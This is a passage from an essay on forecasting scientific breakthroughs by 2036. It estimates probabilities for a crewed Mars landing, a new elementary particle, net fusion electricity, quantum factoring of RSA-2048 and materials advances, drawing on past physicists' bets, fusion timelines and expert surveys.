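|---|---|
| Starships refuel each other in orbit well enough to send one to Mars by May 2033 | 85% |
| An uncrewed ship lands intact by early 2034 | 50% |
| A crewed ship is ready, has funding and leaves by July 2035 | 25% |
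| The crew lands alive by the end of 2036 | 80% |

The product is 8.5%. The 25% is the most doubtful figure, because the crew's ship needs equipment to keep people alive for months or years, and studying a problem can reveal new ones. Day's example is a swelling at the back of the eye that blurs astronauts' vision, sometimes permanently. Doctors hardly recognised it before the 2000s.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can easily make an estimate too low. A forecaster who splits one step into five and gives each 80% has reduced the probability of the original step to 33%, perhaps without noticing. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps worked, or the same obstacle counts twice. In this case the product is close to the 10% from past target dates and the 12% from the waiting time, so 10% is a reasonable figure to carry forward.

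### Adjusting for news and for AI

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would turn from settling Mars to building a city on the Moon. He thought the Moon city might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told an interviewer that the Moon was SpaceX's biggest priority.

A forecaster can adjust for news like this by estimating how much more likely the news would be if the claim were going to fail than if it were going to succeed. Suppose the turn to the Moon is twice as likely if nobody reaches Mars by 2036 as if someone does. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, and doubling the odds against gives 1 to 18, or about 5%. A bigger adjustment would be hard to defend, because the step probabilities were set partly from Musk's latest date for the first landing, which already reflects some of the change.

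AI enters at the next step, through scenarios. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI greatly speeds up research in the next ten years, and that some claim has a 30% chance of coming true if it does and 8% if it doesn't. The overall probability is:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 8% = 16.8%, or about 17%

A forecaster who considered only the more likely scenario would say 8%, less than half the right answer. The forecast also needs a separate written test for what counts as "greatly speeds up". The 40% is only an illustration, because the evidence for faster discovery comes mostly from mathematics and software.

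For Mars, the estimates for the two scenarios should be closer together, because AI can't add launch windows. It might help engineers design life support or find faults sooner, which could let SpaceX use a launch window it would otherwise miss. If the estimate is 5% without a great speed-up and 10% with one, the average is 7%.

### Checking against other forecasts

Related probabilities must be consistent. A crewed Mars landing by 2036 can't be more likely than one by 2040, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Published forecasts sometimes fail such tests. On Metaculus, *Who will be the first group to land a human on Mars?* (casens, 2022) asked about each candidate separately. In November 2025, the forecasts were 65% for SpaceX, 25% for NASA and 15% for China's space agency. These total 105%, which is consistent only if a joint mission can count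 for more than one group.

The Mars estimate passes one simple check, that a later deadline should have a higher probability. The table implies a 43% chance of an uncrewed landing by early 2034. In summer 2026, bettors on the exchange Kalshi gave SpaceX a 28% chance of landing anything on Mars before 2030.

But 7% is well below other forecasters' estimates. In October 2025, 379 people on Metaculus gave a median date of January 2044 for the first human landing on Mars, with a range from November 2036 (25th percentile) to May 2057 (75th percentile). They therefore saw about a 25% chance of a landing by late 2036. These figures appear beside a question by Kostas (2022), *When will the first tourist land on Mars?*

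They answered before SpaceX turned to the Moon. Applying the same adjustment to their estimate lowers it from 25% (odds of 1:3) to 14% (odds of 1:6). That is still twice the estimate from the procedure. There is no strong reason to trust one figure over the other, and their average is about 10%. Isaacman thinks people are 10 to 15 years from Mars. The deadline falls at the early end of that range, which also suggests a low probability.

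### Signs to watch by the end of 2028

A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the number. Otherwise it is tempting to read every later event as confirmation.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Mars probability if it happens | Mars probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Starship refuels another in orbit | 70% | 12% | 5% |
| A Starship lands on the Moon | 35% | 15% | 7% |
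| A government or company commits the money for a crewed landing by 2036 | 15% | 25% | 7% |

The two possible answers in each row, weighted by their chances, average about 10%. They have to, because a forecaster who expects to raise the estimate whatever happens should raise it now.

Musk expects a Moon landing in late 2028. The table gives it only a 35% chance, partly because *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that even the number of refuelling flights is unknown. Musk's dates for Mars are also worth watching. In the summer he expected the uncrewed lander "a few years sooner" than the crew, so perhaps two to four years away, but by December he expected it in five to six years.

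### Two breakthroughs in successive years

Altman's sentence pairs its ideas, with one arriving the year after the other, which is a much stronger claim than saying that both will arrive within the decade. Suppose two independent events each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year of a decade, and so a 20% chance over the whole decade. The chance that both happen in the decade is 4%. Only nine of the 100 possible combinations of years put the second event exactly one year after the first, so the chance of that is 9 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.4%.

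A shared cause such as AI would raise the figure, because both events would tend to happen in the same scenario. Suppose both are possible only if AI greatly speeds up research, which has a 40% chance, and each then has a 5% chance in every year. Each event still has a 2% chance per year overall, but the chance that they happen in successive years, in the right order, rises to 0.9%. Even if both were certain to happen within the decade, with every year equally likely, that chance would be only 9%. The pairing would be likely only if the first breakthrough led quickly to the second, or if both were almost ready at the same time.

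### Rewarding long forecasts early

People have little reason to work hard on a forecast that nobody will score until 2036. One remedy is to also score them on related questions that resolve sooner. Some of these questions can improve the long forecast more than others, as the events in the table of signs to watch show. A 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.090. Learning by 2028 whether anyone had committed the money would improve that to about 0.086, while learning whether the refuelling had worked would improve it only to 0.089.

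In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose measuring how well people judge which questions are most informative, but they acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. The best evidence that early scores help predict later ones is Tetlock's study of nuclear proliferation, in which specialists' early lead lasted for 25 years, though they had no early lead on border changes.

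Another remedy, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say, so organisers can pay out as soon as everyone has answered. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,284 people who, in early June 2021, forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases at the end of the month. Some competed for a prize for accuracy, others competed for a prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score them.

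The two groups that competed on their forecasts did about equally well on the main measure. Their median errors were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average, while the control group's own median was 0.34 below it. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the questions resolved in under a month. Over ten years, the danger is that all the careful forecasters make the same error. In 2022, for example, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for sharing the superforecasters' doubts about AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad and penalised anyone who correctly expected it. Karger and colleagues point out that private information isn't a problem if the other team is likely to find it too. If 50 people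 each have a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but this doesn't help with a discovery that only one laboratory knows about.

Traders in a prediction market can profit before a question is settled, by selling once others come round to their view. Markets work less well over long periods, though, because bets tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if someone has landed on Mars, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. If savings earn 4% a year, $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% should therefore pay at most 7 cents for "yes" and 61 cents for "no". If "yes" trades at 25 cents, "no" costs 75, so the trader has no reason to bet against a price that looks far too high. The trader has no reason to bet either way at any "yes" price between 7 and 39 cents.

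Market prices may overstate the chance of unlikely events years away, because people who bet against them have to wait so long for a small return. In September 2025 the price on Manifold, a play-money market, implied a 7% chance of a person landing on Mars by 2030. A month later forecasters on Metaculus, who don't bet, gave SpaceX a 0.1% chance of doing it before 2030. The Manifold question also covered landings by other countries, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Someone certain that nobody would land could have earned about 7.5% by betting against the Manifold price, but only after waiting more than four years. An exchange can mostly solve this problem by paying interest on stakes.

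But it can't supply informed traders. Bettors had put only about $84,000 on Kalshi's Mars contract. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports a warning that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge.

### What twenty forecasts can show

Even after all the outcomes are known, one person's record is weak evidence of how well calibrated they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty independent claims. On average two come true, but there is a 13% chance that four or more do and a 12% chance that none do. So about a quarter of the time, this forecaster will look far too cautious or far too bold.

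An overcautious forecaster whose 10% claims came true 20% of the time would have only a 59% chance of seeing four or more successes. Telling this forecaster apart from a calibrated one takes many more forecasts. With a hundred such claims, a calibrated forecaster would see 20 or more come true only about once in 500 times.

Few people will publish a hundred ten-year forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If most of the claims depend on whether AI speeds up research, they will tend to come true or fail together, and a hundred forecasts may provide little more evidence than a handful would.

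## Forecasts in physics

Physicists bet with each other unusually often, and their bets usually have written terms and a deadline, so we can score them decades later. Physicists have also made forecasts with specific dates about fusion plants and quantum computers, where the basic physics is known and most of the doubt is about engineering and money.

### Bets on discoveries

Stephen Hawking bet Gordon Kane of the University of Michigan $100 that nobody would find the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the way other elementary particles get their mass. According to National Geographic (2018), they made the bet at a conference in Korea about ten years before the discovery. In July 2012, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, announced that they had found the particle, almost 50 years after theorists proposed it. Hawking conceded on the BBC, and the radio interview *How It Feels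 To Win A Bet Against Stephen Hawking* (2012) replays the clip.

In 2004 the British bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds on several breakthroughs happening by 2010. Physics World's *Taking a chance on physics* gives the opening odds, along with the bookmaker's warning that they were not the true odds of a breakthrough. After bets had come in, the physicist Sean Carroll listed much shorter odds in *Probability of discovery*. The table converts both sets of odds into probabilities, ignoring the bookmaker's margin.

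| Event by 2010 | Opening odds | Later odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LHC's ATLAS experiment finds the Higgs boson | 6/1 (14%) | 3/1 (25%) | Found in 2012 |
| The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves | 500/1 (0.2%) | 2/1 (33%) | Detected in 2015 |
| Someone builds a fusion power station | 100/1 (1%) | 40/1 (2%) | Not yet |

Bets by the public made the forecasts less accurate, raising the average Brier score from 0.007 to 0.058. CORDIS's *Bookmakers cut odds on scientific breakthroughs* reports that 80% of the physicists Ladbrokes consulted saw no chance of detecting gravitational waves by 2010, and none were detected by then.

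Jim Hough, a leader of the British search for gravitational waves, disagreed and staked £25, the most Ladbrokes allowed, according to SpaceDaily's *UK Scientist Gambles On Gravitational Waves* (2004). In *Gambling on Gravitational Waves* (2004), Hough says physicists were certain to find the waves "in or around 2010 when LIGO is upgraded". The upgrade took until 2015, five years later than Hough forecast, but LIGO did then detect its first wave, within days of starting up again.

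Many physicists were wrong about supersymmetry, the theory that every known elementary particle has an undiscovered partner. They had good reasons to hope for it. According to Physics Forums, superstring theory needs these partners, which might also solve a severe problem with the energy of empty space and would help to unify the forces. In 2000, physicists at a meeting in Copenhagen began a bet on whether the partners would be found. Twenty eventually signed "yes" and 24 "no", betting cognac worth at least $100 a bottle (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

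Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* reports that the collider was delayed and that the bet's final deadline was 16 June 2016. No supersymmetric partner particle had been found by then, so the "yes" side lost. Signatories could change sides before the deadline, but few did, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy (2016), which hosted the settlement.

The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek bet the theorist Garrett Lisi $1,000 that the LHC would find superparticles, and lost even after they extended the deadline by a year (Physics Today, *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC*, 2016). According to Gizmodo, Wilczek also bet 100 chocolate Nobel medals that a partner particle would be found by 2019, but none was. The physicist Jacques Distler lost $750 on a broader bet that the LHC would find new physics.

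In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize by 2020 for superstring theory or any other theory that unites all the forces. Horgan won when the 2019 prize went to work in cosmology and astronomy. Horgan's *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* puts the stake at $1,000, while Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet* puts it at $2,000, perhaps counting both sides. The bet was easier for Horgan than it looks, because the Nobel committee often waits decades to honor a discovery, and a correct theory published in 2010 might well have missed the deadline.

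### Why some discoveries were easier to forecast

The Higgs boson and gravitational waves were easier to forecast than supersymmetry for two reasons. Each followed from a well-tested theory, and physicists knew roughly how sensitive an instrument had to be to detect them. The Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity, predicted how a Higgs of any given mass would behave, and the LHC could search the whole plausible range of masses. Most of the remaining doubt was about when the instruments would be ready.

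Supersymmetry doesn't fix the masses of the partner particles, so they may be too heavy for any existing machine to produce, and the losers could settle the bet without giving up the theory. David Gross, who had lost a separate bet, told the Copenhagen gathering that he still believed in supersymmetry, though perhaps not in its simplest form. According to *Not Ever Wrong*, a blog post about the event, Gerard 't Hooft, who had signed "no", and Hawking replied that the LHC should have detected something if the usual arguments were right. They had the better argument about the versions of the theory that made the LHC seem promising. A forecaster who considers whether an elegant theory is true, but not whether a particular machine can test it, will overestimate the probability of a discovery.

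### What "solving high-energy physics" could mean

Altman's phrase could mean different things, some much more likely than others to happen by 2036. A convincing theory that unites gravity with the other forces could come quickly, now that AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics, although no proof-checker can verify that a theory describes the real world.

Confirming the theory by experiment would be harder. Physicists think the forces merge at energies around a trillion times higher than the LHC reaches, so they would need to look for indirect effects at lower energies. Resolving every major puzzle, including the nature of dark matter and the origin of neutrino masses, would take several discoveries, and some may need instruments that nobody has designed.

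Forecasts of a "theory of everything" can be inconsistent when forecasters leave the phrase undefined. Manifold's *Will a Nobel Prize in Physics be given for progress* links to two questions on the play-money market about whether physicists will find such a theory by 2040. The wording shown is identical, but one stood at 27% and the other at 45%.

The discovery of a new particle is easier to define, and several instruments could lead to one before 2036. CERN plans to close the LHC from mid-2026 to 2030 and reopen it with a much higher collision rate. The Belle II experiment in Japan looks for small deviations in the decays of known particles, and underground detectors in the United States, Italy and China search for dark matter. Two large neutrino experiments, Hyper-Kamiokande in Japan and DUNE in the United States, should start around 2028 and 2030. None of these will reach much higher energies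 than the LHC has. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC would not open until the 2040s.

### A particle outside the Standard Model

A testable claim might read: "By the end of 2036, the Particle Data Group will list as established an elementary particle that is not in the Standard Model." The group is an international collaboration that publishes the field's reference tables. The word "elementary" excludes particles made of known quarks, dozens of which the LHC has discovered.

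The last elementary particle discovered without an accepted theory requiring it was the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, in 1975. The waiting-time formula therefore gives a 10/61, or 16%, chance of another such discovery within ten years. A second reference class is the four bets above on new particles or new physics at the LHC, all of which failed. Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%, but the four bets depended on one machine and are hardly separate trials.

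Both figures are too high for the next ten years. Since 1975 physicists have repeatedly opened colliders with much more energy than earlier ones, but they won't open another before 2037. They have also searched the LHC's energy range for 16 years without success. If this evidence is three times as likely without a discovery by 2036 as with one, the odds of a discovery fall from 10:51 to 10:153, a probability of about 6%.

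The alternative is to multiply the remaining steps. The figures are judgements.

| Step, assuming that every step above it has succeeded | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new particle exists within reach of experiments running before 2036 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| One experiment finds it convincingly by the end of 2035 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Others confirm it and the Particle Data Group lists it by the end of 2036 | 40% | 60% | 75% |
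| Product | 1% | 4% | 11% |

The second step is hard partly because evidence builds up slowly. Physicists normally claim a discovery only when a signal is five standard deviations above the background, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. A signal's significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so turning a hint of 2.5 standard deviations into a discovery takes four times as much data. The improved LHC will have had only about five years to collect it.

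The two methods give 6% and 4%, so 5% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 1–11%. AI makes little difference because, although it may find signals that people missed in old data, it can't produce collisions while the LHC is closed. If the chance is 6% with a great speed-up in research and 4.5% without one, and the speed-up has the same illustrative 40% chance as before, the average is still about 5%.

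### Seventy years of fusion forecasts

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. At a conference in 1955, Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people would generate electricity from fusion in a couple of decades. When asked again about two years later, he answered "twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. Unlike most later forecasters, he kept to his original date.

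*History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that predicted about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 story headed "Power within 30 years". In 2010 Ed Moses, then director of the US National Ignition Facility, promised "clean fusion power this decade", according to the Long Now Foundation's *A fusion breakthrough*. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) reports that Tri Alpha expected a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and that in 2014 Lockheed expected a small prototype power plant within five years.

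All six dates have passed without a fusion plant. Some of the forecasters may have assumed funding that never came. *History of Prime Movers* reports that US fusion spending averaged about $1 billion a year between 1975 and 1982 but only $300–400 million between 2000 and 2012, which was too little for fusion ever to succeed, according to a 1976 plan.

In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) describes a pattern in 60 years of briefings. The predicted wait for a reactor matched the age of the research programmes, at 10 years when they were 10 years old and 20 years when they were 20. The waiting-time formula gives the same forecasts from the programme's age alone, because it puts the chance of success at 50% once the future wait equals the past one.

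*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) fitted curves to estimates of how far off fusion was, taken from 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022. It concludes that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong. Its figures for the first fusion electricity, converted into calendar dates, show how far the predicted date moved.

| Year of the estimate | Expected wait | Expected date |
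|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted date receded by almost 30 years in two decades and then stopped receding. This is mildly encouraging, but the data are rough. At least ten of the 45 statements are versions of the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", which Takeda and colleagues counted as an estimate of 50 years. Most of these concern commercial plants, so the dates in the table are less affected.

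### Ignition, ITER and the companies

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved fusion ignition, which its managers had originally aimed to do by 2012. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. This was a breakthrough in physics but a long way from a power plant, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Whether a forecast of "net energy" by 2022 came true depends on whether the judge counts the energy delivered to the pellet or the energy drawn from the grid.

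ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, shows how far a schedule can slip even when governments keep paying. In 2006 its planners expected to start it up in 2016. They moved the date to 2019, then to 2025, and in 2024 to 2034, with the main fusion fuel to follow in 2039. The planned start has therefore slipped by 18 years, though this somewhat overstates the delay because the 2034 start is more ambitious than the brief test originally planned for 2016. ITER won't generate electricity, so its success wouldn't fulfill a forecast about fusion power plants.

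Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak, which confines hot fuel with magnets in a ring-shaped chamber. In August 2026, Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The company designed it to release more than ten times the energy needed to sustain the reaction, so it could fall well short of that target and still break even. Outside reviewers had worried most about the magnets, and the company has now tested 13 of the main ones. Shankland works for the company, but the margin in the design is a reason for optimism. Investors put in another $1 billion in summer 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

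*Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that Helion, a company Altman chairs and backs, has promised Microsoft electricity by 2028. That month Helion received two state licences for its Orion plant, and it says it is the first company with the approvals to build and run a fusion power plant (*Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, World Nuclear News, 2026). By September Helion was "quietly hedging on its timeline", according to *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). Manheimer quotes a report that Helion once expected to reach scientific breakeven by 2017, a date it missed. Manheimer considers the remaining obstacles too great and expects all the private companies to fail.

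### A fusion plant delivering net electricity

The claim is that by the end of 31 December 2036, a fusion plant will have delivered more electricity to a grid over seven consecutive days than the whole site consumed, according to the grid operator. The seven-day requirement prevents a company from qualifying with one burst of stored power.

None of six earlier dates was met, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/8 (12.5%) chance that a plant succeeds by 2036. The waiting-time formula, counting from Bhabha's forecast in 1955, gives 10/81 (12%). Neither figure accounts for a tokamak that is nearly ready to run and has the money to do so. If such a tokamak is twice as likely to exist when a plant will succeed by 2036 as when none will, the odds of success rise from 1:7 to 2:7, a probability of 22%.

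The first three rows of the table list the steps for a plant based on SPARC or a similar tokamak. The fifth row covers every other design, including Helion's, and the last row combines the two routes as if they were independent.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tokamak releases more fusion energy than it takes to heat the fuel by the end of 2029 | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| A power plant based on it is running by the end of 2035 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
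| That plant delivers net electricity by the end of 2036 | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Product for tokamaks | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| Some other design delivers net electricity by the end of 2036 | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Either route succeeds | 7% | 22% | 41% |

The second row is the most doubtful. If SPARC succeeds in 2028 and a plant then takes five years to build and two to bring to full power, the plant will be ready in 2035, so a two-year delay would miss the deadline. A company can save time by starting construction before the results are in, but it needs investors who accept the risk. AI may shorten the design work more than the construction. Averaging the 27% chance if research speeds up greatly and the 18% chance if it doesn't again gives an estimate of about 22%, with a range of 7–41%.

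The low end of the range for each claim comes from setting every input low, and the high end from setting every input high. The inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high. The ranges show how far reasonable people could disagree, and are not 95% intervals. The next table lists what should change the estimates.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Claim | If it happens | If it doesn't |
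|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC releases more energy than it takes to heat the fuel | 60% | Fusion | 29% | 11% |
| Helion supplies any electricity to the grid | 10% | Fusion | 60% | 18% |
| Two independent experiments report strong hints of the same new particle | 3% | Particle | 40% | 4% |

### Quantum computers and RSA-2048

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough one could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a number 2,048 bits long. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has sponsored a nearly annual survey of experts on how likely it is that someone will build a machine able to do this in under 24 hours.

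The experts choose from seven ranges, such as 5–30% or 30–70%. The organisers average the bottoms of the chosen ranges to get a low reading and the tops to get a high one. The first row below comes from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022). In the second row, for 2023, the low reading comes from the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* and the high reading from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The other two rows come from Mosca and Piani's full reports, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

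| Edition | Experts | Chance within ten years, low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10% | 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 17% | 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% | 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% | 49% |

Most of the rise in the low reading comes from the passage of time. In 2022 the experts gave 10% for the next ten years and 31% for the next 15. Linear interpolation gives about 23% by 2035, the year that the 2025 edition's ten-year question covers. The experts' estimate for 2035 has therefore risen by only about five percentage points, to 28%. By contrast, one respondent to the 2023 survey had deliberately given roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, which pushes the expected date back a year each time.

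Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, overstates the problem in a 2026 review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* when he argues that two or three people could produce a dramatic change because there are only 26 experts and the ranges are so wide. If three experts move from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range, the low reading rises by about three points and the high one by about five, while the latest rises were nine and 15 points. But the panel's membership also changed, and the organisers' company sells protection against quantum attacks, a conflict of interest they disclose. Nobody can score the first ten-year answers until 2029.

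The experts had reason to become more optimistic, because theorists have found ways to break the code with far fewer qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone devices in the machine. Many of these must work together as one reliable *logical* qubit. Gidney cut the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered it to under 100,000 with a more efficient method of correcting errors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) lowered it to about 23,000 with qubits designed to suppress one kind of error.

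These headline figures exaggerate the progress on the survey's question, because most of the smaller machines would take longer than 24 hours.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Under 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Yes |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Not shown |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | No |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | No |
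| Pappalardo, faster version | 611,000 | 1.25 hours | Yes |

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), from November, allows a fairer comparison. On the kind of hardware that Gidney assumes, it estimates that a run would need 3.18 million qubits, about a sixth of the 2019 figure, and take 16.2 hours. On a more speculative design, the same method needs 51,703 qubits and 13.5 hours. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search driven by language models that cut the number of resource-intensive logical operations from 2.7 billion in the 2019 design to under a billion.

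A forecaster in 2019 who extended the trend in qubit numbers to a fixed target of 20 million would have predicted too late a date. If the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every two years, a sixfold fall in the target would bring the date forward by about five years. It is harder to forecast how much further the target will fall, because each cut came from a new idea.

Google's 105-qubit Willow chip passed an important test by combining physical qubits into one logical qubit that lasted more than twice as long as the best of them. The hardware is still far from breaking RSA-2048, which would take more than a thousand logical qubits working together for hours or days. Bashir (2025) reports that forecasters on Metaculus nevertheless moved their date for the first quantum factoring of an RSA number from 2052 to 2034, although a number shorter than 2,048 bits might count. *$2050 that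 no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050* is a more skeptical forecast, made as a public offer to bet.

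## Forecasts about new materials

A forecast about a new material may refer to when someone first makes it or when someone first sells a product that depends on it. These events are often a decade or more apart, because the first sample is usually tiny and nobody yet knows how to make the material by the kilogram. Altman's "major breakthrough in materials science" could mean either.

### From the laboratory to the market

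In 1980, John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported that lithium cobalt oxide would work as the positive electrode of a battery. Sony began selling the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, so a forecast of ten years would have been one year too short.

Carbon nanotubes and graphene also reached the market, but mostly in uses other than those that made them famous. After Sumio Iijima described nanotubes in 1991, enthusiasts proposed them for space-elevator cables and for transistors to replace silicon. In 2014 IBM hoped to have nanotube transistors ready soon after 2020, but commercial processors still use silicon, and companies sell nanotubes mainly as an additive for battery electrodes and plastics. Physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, in 2004, and by 2013 the sports company Head was selling tennis rackets that contained it. A forecast of a graphene product within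 ten years was therefore correct, but forecasting graphene chips in that time was a mistake because physicists knew from the start that graphene lacks a band gap, the property that lets a transistor switch off fully.

Experts tend to expect new materials and devices to come into use within a few years of being technically realized. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019) gives preliminary results for 101 topics on materials and devices from Japan's eleventh survey. The longest expected gap between technical realization and use in society was six years. For the 11 topics on materials themselves, the average was 3.4 years. For example, the experts expected a polymer that conducts as well as copper at room temperature to be technically realized in 2032 and in use by 2035.

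These gaps look too short. Lithium-ion batteries took 11 years, and most of the technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took more than ten to get from prototype to market. The comparison isn't exact, because "technical realization" can come later than a first discovery. Still, a forecaster who adds three or four years to a discovery date will usually be too early.

### Two kinds of solar cell

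Experts in Japan's 1971 survey expected solar-cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and Yokoo lists this topic as realized. In 1987 experts expected large-area cells of amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure, to exceed 20% efficiency in practical use by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004. Assessors judged the topic unrealized at the end of 2009.

Both forecasts specified the same efficiency, but the later one also required a large area, practical use and amorphous silicon as the material. The experts had some reason for optimism about amorphous silicon, because their 1982 forecast that it would pass 8% in practical use by 1990 had come true. But 20% was two and a half times as high, and success at 8% did not show that the material could reach it. Meanwhile, crystalline silicon was improving and getting cheaper. The ninth survey no longer specified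 a material, and experts expected cheap, large-area, thin-film cells with 20% efficiency to be in general use by 2027.

### Superconductors since 1911

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below its *transition temperature*. Physicists measure this in kelvins (K) above absolute zero, so a room at 20 °C is at 293 K. The table combines figures from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026), *Ternary superconducting hydrides stabilized via Th and Ce elements at mild pressures*, and *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025). One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

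| Year | Material | Transition temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium | 23 K | Ordinary |
| 1987 | YBCO, a copper oxide | 93 K | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Hg1223, a mercury-based copper oxide | 133 K | Ordinary |
| 1994 | Hg1223 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2014 | Hydrogen sulfide | 203 K | 155 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250 K | 170 GPa |
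| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | Hg1223, after rapid release of pressure | 151 K | Ordinary |

Extending a line through these records gives very different dates depending on the starting year. A forecaster who extended the line from 1911 to 1974 would have expected 27 K in 1987, when the record reached 93 K. A line from 1974 to 1993 reaches room temperature in about 2021, while a line from 1911 to 1993 reaches it in about 2095. The record at ordinary pressure did not rise for 33 years after 1993.

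The record rises in jumps because each large advance came from a new kind of material or a new technique. Slides on the National Academies website list a different route for each ordinary-pressure record since the 1970s: adjusting the composition of a known compound, finding a new family of compounds, using high pressure, and trapping a high-pressure state. Once researchers have found the best member of a family, further work on that family adds little. The high-pressure record shows the same pattern. According to *The preface* by Zhang, Mao and Xie (2024), hydrogen sulfide ended a 20-year wait.

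### What people expected

The superconductor YBCO caused great excitement in 1987 because it works in liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Newspapers wrote about levitating trains and power lines without losses, and President Reagan told a federal conference that the world was on the threshold of a new age. Few of these forecasts had dates. Almost four decades later, hospital MRI scanners still typically use niobium-titanium, an older alloy that needs liquid helium. YBCO and its relatives are brittle ceramics, and engineers took many years to make them into long, flexible tape.

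Japan's 1992 panel expected room-temperature superconductors to be used extensively in industrial products by 2008, although nobody had found such a material. If the material had taken 11 years to go from discovery to sale, as the lithium-ion battery did, someone would have had to discover it by 1997 for even a first product to be on sale by 2008. The assessors attributed the forecast's failure to technical difficulty, but the panel had also allowed only 16 years for both discovery and commercial development.

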